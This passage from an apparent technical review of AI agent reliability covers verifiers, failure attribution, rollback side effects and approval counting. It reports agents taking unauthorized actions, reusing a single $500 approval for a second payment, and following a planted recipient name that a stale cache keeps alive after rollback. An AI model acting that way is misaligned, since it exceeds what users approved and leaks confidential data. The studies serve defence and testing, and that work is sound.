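Each requirement starts as "pending". It becomes "verified" when the verifier finds enough evidence for it and "invalidated" when the evidence contradicts it, for example because a later action overwrote the work. Otherwise its status stays the same. In the wallpaper task, the agent appeared to have exported the image, but the verifier found no file and left the requirement pending. The agent moved on to the wallpaper only after the file was on disk.

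The verifier can request one of seven kinds of read-only check, such as searching a file for a phrase or reading a spreadsheet cell. Ordinary code runs the check, and a clear yes or no overrides the model's judgment based on the screen. If the check is inconclusive, that judgment stands.

These are the success rates in percent on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks:

| Model | Model alone | Best of three other harnesses | StructAgent |
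|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0 | 43.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6 | 60.2 | 62.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.2 | Not tested | 78.9 |

StructAgent greatly improved the two weaker models, but so did other harnesses that don't give a verifier sole control of the record. It led the best of these by only 2 to 4 points, and by about 1 point on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks. The model that judged the Mind2Web tasks disagreed with human graders in 14% of a sample.

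Wu and colleagues also compared StructAgent's verifier with one that used only screenshots, on 354 runs with Qwen3.5-27B. StructAgent's verifier recognized 81% of the tasks that were truly completed, up from 67% with the screenshot version. When the two disagreed about intermediate steps, StructAgent's was right in 63 of 100 cases and the screenshot version in 31, with 6 unclear. These results support checking files and application data directly. They don't show the separate effect of letting only the verifier record progress. Testing that would require a version that keeps the same checks but lets the planner update the record.

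### Who checks the verifier

StructAgent's verifier uses the same model as the agent by default. StructAgent's reported scores imply that more than a quarter of the completions the verifier accepted were false. When Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs, they attributed 30% to the verifier, 30% to the planner and 33% to the component that carries out actions.

A model also writes the list of requirements, following instructions to list milestones whose loss would force the agent to redo other work. Summer Yue's rule about waiting for approval doesn't fit that description, so the verifier might never have checked it.

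Verification is most reliable when code can test the result without judging quality. In Minecraft, StructAgent's verifier can count the items in the player's inventory. The system completed 76% of the tasks there, compared with a published 59% for an earlier agent, Optimus-1, although it did worse on stone tools. On the desktop, the verifier could often check programming and system settings tasks using files and command output, while slides and documents more often required a judgment about how something looked.

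But a firm test covers only what somebody thought to test. Shah and Kathrotia cite APEX-Harm, a benchmark of shared workspaces in which agents often produced a correct document but also took an unauthorized action, so a test of the document alone would pass. They also cite a coding benchmark in which neglected duties were more common than forbidden actions, and off-the-shelf models found at most 49% of the neglected duties.

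Without a firm test, a checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the agent. If an agent gets 20% of tasks wrong and an independent checker misses one error in ten, 2% of tasks end with an undetected error. If the checker misses nine in ten, as StateAct's did, 18% do. A checker might make different mistakes if it uses another model or consults another source. Programmers can also write a separate check for each application. StateAct notes that such checks agree with human reviewers better than a model's judgment does, but they have to be written and maintained.

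### Finding the step that went wrong

After a failure, an operator needs to know where it began. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems where several agents worked together. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and *τ*⁽*ᵗ*⁾ is the run *τ* with the mistake at step *t* corrected, this is the smallest *t* for which:

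*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽*ᵗ*⁾) = 0

Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures, an average of 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Models then searched for the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly splitting it and choosing the half they judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

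Newer models do better with the same three methods. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran them and added a method that traces how later steps used earlier ones. In one run, one agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* while comparing two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. DeFA linked these steps and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error, because the table from step 12 included the film.

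The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method found the exact step, as a range across three models:

| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro (300 text runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 15–18 | 68–72 |
| Step by step | 22–27 | 66–72 |
| Repeated halving | 32–38 | 64–70 |
| DeFA | 49–53 | 76–80 |

According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's builders made each failure by inserting one controlled error into a successful run, and kept only the cases where that error changed the outcome. Real failures often contain several mistakes, and experts may disagree about which one was decisive, so the higher scores on this benchmark don't mean that the problem is nearly solved.

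Scores on the original benchmark should also be compared with a baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a simple program that looked for signs such as error messages and repeated text. On 58 failures from a hand-built system, the program found the right step 17.2% of the time, the same as GPT-4o. On failures from automatically generated systems, GPT-4o did much better, finding the right step 30.2% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the program.

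Even in DeFA's best results on Who&When, an operator who rolled back to the step it identified would choose the wrong one almost half the time. Detailed records of each transfer, like those Shah and Kathrotia tested, should help because the method wouldn't have to infer which information a step used.

### What rewinding leaves behind

Once the operator has found the mistake, the obvious remedy is to return the conversation to an earlier point. This changes what the model reads next, but it doesn't reverse what the agent did:

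| What the agent changed | After rewinding only the conversation | What else the harness must do |
|---|---|---|
| Files and running programs | The changes remain | Restore a checkpoint of the machine |
| Sent messages and submitted forms | The recipient still has them | Send a correction or cancel, if possible |
| Stored memories | Later sessions can retrieve them | Reverse the writes made since that point |
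| The session log | The agent may load the abandoned steps again | Mark them as abandoned |
| The server's KV cache | The model may still be affected by deleted text | Restore or rebuild the cache |

In the last row, the harness deletes part of the conversation but the server continues from its saved computations, so the model behaves as if the deleted text were still there.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested an agent that had to send a confidential report to an approved recipient, "finance-desk". While exploring one branch, the agent read a note that named a different recipient, "red-canary". The application rejected that branch, removed it from the transcript and told the agent to deliver the report. In some cases the agent sent it to red-canary, although that name appeared nowhere in the new request.

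To show that the cache was responsible, Zhang and Yang gave the model the same new text twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. They tested 63 cases, combining seven models, three sources for the note and three levels of insistence. The models sent the report to the wrong recipient in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one. The errors also disappeared when they replaced only the attacker's name in the old cache with neutral text of the same length.

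Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each failed in all nine of their cases, while three of the other five models never failed. All seven were open models with at most 36 billion parameters, so the 25 failures don't indicate how often a frontier model would make this mistake. Telling five of the models to distrust rejected content reduced their failures only from 25 to 14 out of 45, since nothing in the cache marked the content as rejected.

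Whether a system is exposed depends on how it reuses the cache. Zhang and Yang classified common set-ups from their documentation and tested the three exposed ones:

| Set-up | Exposed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM and SGLang (inference servers) | No | They reuse the cache only for text in the new request |
| llama.cpp server | Usually not | It drops the cache from the point where the new request differs, but an application can save and reload an old cache |
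| A harness that resends the full history, with no cache kept between turns | No | The server computes everything again from the current transcript |
| Hugging Face Transformers with one cache kept across turns | Yes | It adds each new turn to the old cache |
| A server session that keeps its own cache | Yes | The session continues from the old cache |
| LangGraph's "time travel" with such a cache | Yes | It rewinds the transcript but not the cache |
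| Caches hidden inside commercial services | Unknown | Outsiders can't inspect them |

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, works as described, since rewinding the server is not one of its stated features. The problem comes from combining two parts that each work correctly. An application can fix it by rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the point before the rejected branch, or restoring a saved copy. All three worked in every case the researchers tried, and none affects other users of the server. For a commercial service that doesn't expose its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest resending the whole prompt without any server-side state, or changing the start of the prompt so that no cached text matches.

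### One approval, two payments

A rollback or retry can also make an old approval usable again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who approves one $500 transfer. The software issues a token, a digital permit that works only once, and the transfer succeeds. But the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks to make the transfer again. The software checks that the user approved this transfer and issues a new token. The agent uses it to send another $500, for a total of $1,000 on one approval.

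To measure how often agents propose a risky action again when its outcome is uncertain, Xu and colleagues tested three model families on 282 such actions. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after the agent restarted or handed over the work. A system that tracked only individual tokens issued a new token every time.

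Their remedy is to count uses of the approval itself. A database outside the prompt stores the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of permitted uses, *b*. A repeated request finds the existing record instead of creating another. Before acting, the harness marks one use as "prepared", and only one process can do this even if several try at once. After the action it marks the use as "committed". If the harness crashes in between, it resumes the same use with the same idempotency key. The design aims to guarantee that:

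actions carried out ≤ uses started ≤ uses issued ≤ *b*

The first inequality holds only if the receiving service recognizes the key. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process, the system never exceeded the approved number of actions when the service recognized the key. Duplicate actions reappeared when the service did not recognize it.

The count has to be stored outside the conversation, or a rollback would reset it to zero. The software also has to recognize the same action when it is worded differently. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent requests that escaped detection from 13.9% to 0.9%. A mistake in the trusted settings does far more damage. When Xu and colleagues gave tools that change things a read-only label, 97% of their security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

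### Actions that no rollback can reverse

The last chance to prevent harm from sending a message or submitting a form is just before the action. A harness can hold the action for validation, as Cordon does, or ask the user. Shah and Kathrotia also describe web agents that use a learned model of how websites behave to predict the result of a click, then choose among the possible actions. This lets an agent compare actions without taking them, but the predictions can be wrong, and an agent that has misunderstood the task may approve a harmful result.

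Where the task permits, a safer approach is to replace the action with a reversible one. An agent can move emails to the trash without emptying it, save a message as a draft, or schedule a payment for the next day. Using the trash would have limited the damage in Yue's inbox even if her rule had disappeared and no verifier had noticed. A delay only helps if someone checks before it ends, so an agent that runs unattended for a week needs a longer delay than one whose user returns every evening.

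### When an agent could work unattended

The more a mistake costs, the more reliable an agent must be before its user can stop checking its work. Suppose that a person can review a $500 payment for $2 and always catches a wrong one, and that a wrong payment loses the full amount. Skipping the review saves money only if fewer than 0.4% of payments are wrong. By the same 3/*n* rule as for attack tests, the agent would need to make about 750 payments in a row without a mistake to support skipping the review. If a mistake cost $50,000 instead, it would need 75,000. When an action is rare and a mistake would be expensive, keeping a human reviewer is easier than proving that the agent doesn't need one.

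These trials would have to resemble the real work, including long histories, compaction, lost confirmations and crashes. Testers should count mistakes using the bank's records or the mail server, since StateAct's figures show that a pass from the agent's own checker can mean little. They should also stop the agent partway through its tasks, roll it back, and inspect the files, stored memories, cache and remaining approvals before letting it continue.

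StateAct's results on general office work are far below this standard, although the benchmark is hard and newer models may do better. An agent that edits code in a separate copy, with good tests and no access to outside services, could meet the standard much sooner, because its mistakes would do little harm and a person could discard the copy. A new model or harness would need new trials, since it may make different kinds of mistakes.
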